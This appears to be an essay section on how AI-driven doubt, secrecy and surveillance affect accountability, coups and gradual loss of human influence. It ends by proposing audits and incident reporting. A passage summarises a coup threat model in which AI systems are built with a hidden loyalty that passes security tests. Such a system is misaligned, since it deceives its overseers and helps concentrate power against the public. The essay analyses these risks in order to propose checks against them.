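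The Grok case suggests that secrecy is a bigger obstacle than forgery. Anyone on X could see the answers, and the company accepted that they were real. But it denied having authorised the change that produced them, and outsiders could not check this without its internal records. As with MH17, the dispute was over who was responsible, and nobody needed to fake anything to make that hard to establish.

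Repeated testing can also replace a disputed screenshot. Suppose a chatbot gives a slanted answer to 2 percent of the people who ask a certain question. Most of them will never notice, and the company can call one user's screenshot a forgery. But a researcher who asks 100 times has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one slanted answer, and other researchers can repeat the test until the company changes the model. Anyone with access to the models can repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment in much the same way, by sending the same pairs of requests.

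Leaked documents can also be convincing without a recording. The Zhanggong emails contained thousands of posts that researchers could analyse in detail, and forging that many consistently would have been hard. AI makes the writing easier, but a forger would still have to match posts and accounts that exist elsewhere. An insider who testifies under oath can add details that investigators can check.

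### Seizing power with AI

Someone planning a coup has traditionally needed many other people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
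- The leaders of an AI company build systems with a hidden loyalty to themselves. The systems pass security tests, and armed forces and governments then adopt them.
- A small group keeps the most capable AI to itself and uses its advantage in weapons, strategy, hacking and persuasion to gain power until it can take over.

This is a forecast, since nobody has carried out such a coup. Public information matters mainly because the plotters would have to hide what their AI systems can do and whom those systems obey. Persuasion is one of several tools they might use. None of the three routes requires manufactured doubt, though it could make an insider's warning easier to dismiss.

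Doubt could stop an ordinary coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so plotters seize radio and television stations to make their victory look certain. If officers suspect that a broadcast is fake, they have a reason to wait.

But the government under attack has to broadcast as well. On the night of 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers forced a state television presenter to read a statement saying they had taken power. President Erdoğan then appeared on another channel, through a video call on a presenter's phone, and asked people to take to the streets. Large crowds did, and the coup failed. If the same broadcasts aired in 2026, viewers might wonder whether either was real.

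How doubt affects a coup therefore depends on whom the plotters need. Doubt about who is winning can ruin a plan that needs other officers to join, but it helps plotters whose AI systems already do those officers' work, because they only need everybody else to hesitate. Such plotters might still struggle to be recognised as a legitimate government afterwards, particularly by other countries, but they would depend much less on recognition at home.

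### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers can strike, consumers can buy something else, and a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive. If AI replaces most human work, these sources of influence weaken. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens.

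Companies and governments that kept people in charge would also lose out to competitors that did not. The losses could reinforce one another, because companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and so become even richer.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not notice and stop this mainly because of competition and the links between the economy, culture and the state. They add that economic growth might hide the change by keeping people comfortable while they lose influence. AI could also give states more power over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

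Doubt could make that last problem worse, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even people with accurate information about every step could be unable to stop, because any company or country that stopped alone would fall behind. Good information would help only if they could use it to coordinate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while firms and governments still needed human workers, those workers would keep much of their influence.

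### When a ruler no longer needs doubt

A ruler who can identify and arrest every organiser has less need to confuse the public. In the earlier example from Guriev and Treisman's model, citizens tolerated any ruler they thought at least 30 percent likely to be competent. If automated policing raised the harm citizens suffered by revolting from a fifth to half of the benefit of having a competent ruler, that threshold would fall to zero. Citizens would then tolerate a ruler they knew to be incompetent, so neither propaganda nor doubt would affect the ruler's survival.

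No government has clearly reached that point. The Insider describes a Chinese network of more than 600 million cameras, some of which can recognise people by the way they walk or alert the authorities when someone unfolds a banner. Yet China still censors its chatbots and social media, so surveillance has not replaced control of information there. Russia is much further behind. By May 2026 only about 7 percent of its 15 million cameras were connected to AI. Its security service also ordered a system to find activists and predict protests by analysing the news, but the contractor failed to complete it.

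Doubt is therefore likely to matter most to rulers who still depend on human police, soldiers and officials. It could help such a ruler stay in power while building a system that later makes public opinion matter less. This connection between today's propaganda and a future concentration of power is plausible but speculative. A ruler with enough money and loyal officers could build the same system without confusing anyone.

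### Checks that do not depend on footage

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI companies test their systems for hidden loyalties, give several independent organisations access to their most capable models, and enforce rules against helping with a coup. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These checks address secrecy directly and would be useful whether or not the public could trust video.

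Ball and Hackemann want independent auditors to see how companies train and restrict their models. The EU's AI Act already makes companies disclose some of this to the authorities. Such oversight does not help when a company is outside the law's reach or the state is the censor, so Ball and Hackemann also call for standard tests of political bias and suppressed information that work without the company's cooperation. Existing tests cover only some countries and subjects. Full Fact is developing a test of chatbots' accuracy and says that no independent public-interest body systematically evaluates chatbots.

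Competition between chatbots would also limit what any one owner could hide, but conflicting answers may create doubt. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on only 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On another 13.6 percent, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. People who consult both may discover that one is slanted, or they may conclude that nobody can know what is true.

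X could make a simpler change by letting Community Notes, which users write to correct posts, also confirm them. Readers need that confirmation when someone has called genuine footage fake. Of the questioned posts on which Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4 percent to be true, so people often doubt accurate posts. Wack and Warren found 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in their sample, all of them hidden from ordinary readers. X says it plans to allow such notes to be displayed, but its published code still excluded them in August 2026.

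Some laws now require companies to report serious AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires similar reports on the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce that requirement in August 2026.

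These laws focus on physical harm and other severe dangers, so a secret instruction that made a chatbot's political answers misleading might never have to be reported. The reports also go to governments rather than straight to the public, which works when a company is hiding something from the state but not when the state is involved. In that case, courts, legislators or journalists would need their own access to the records, or an insider willing to talk to them.
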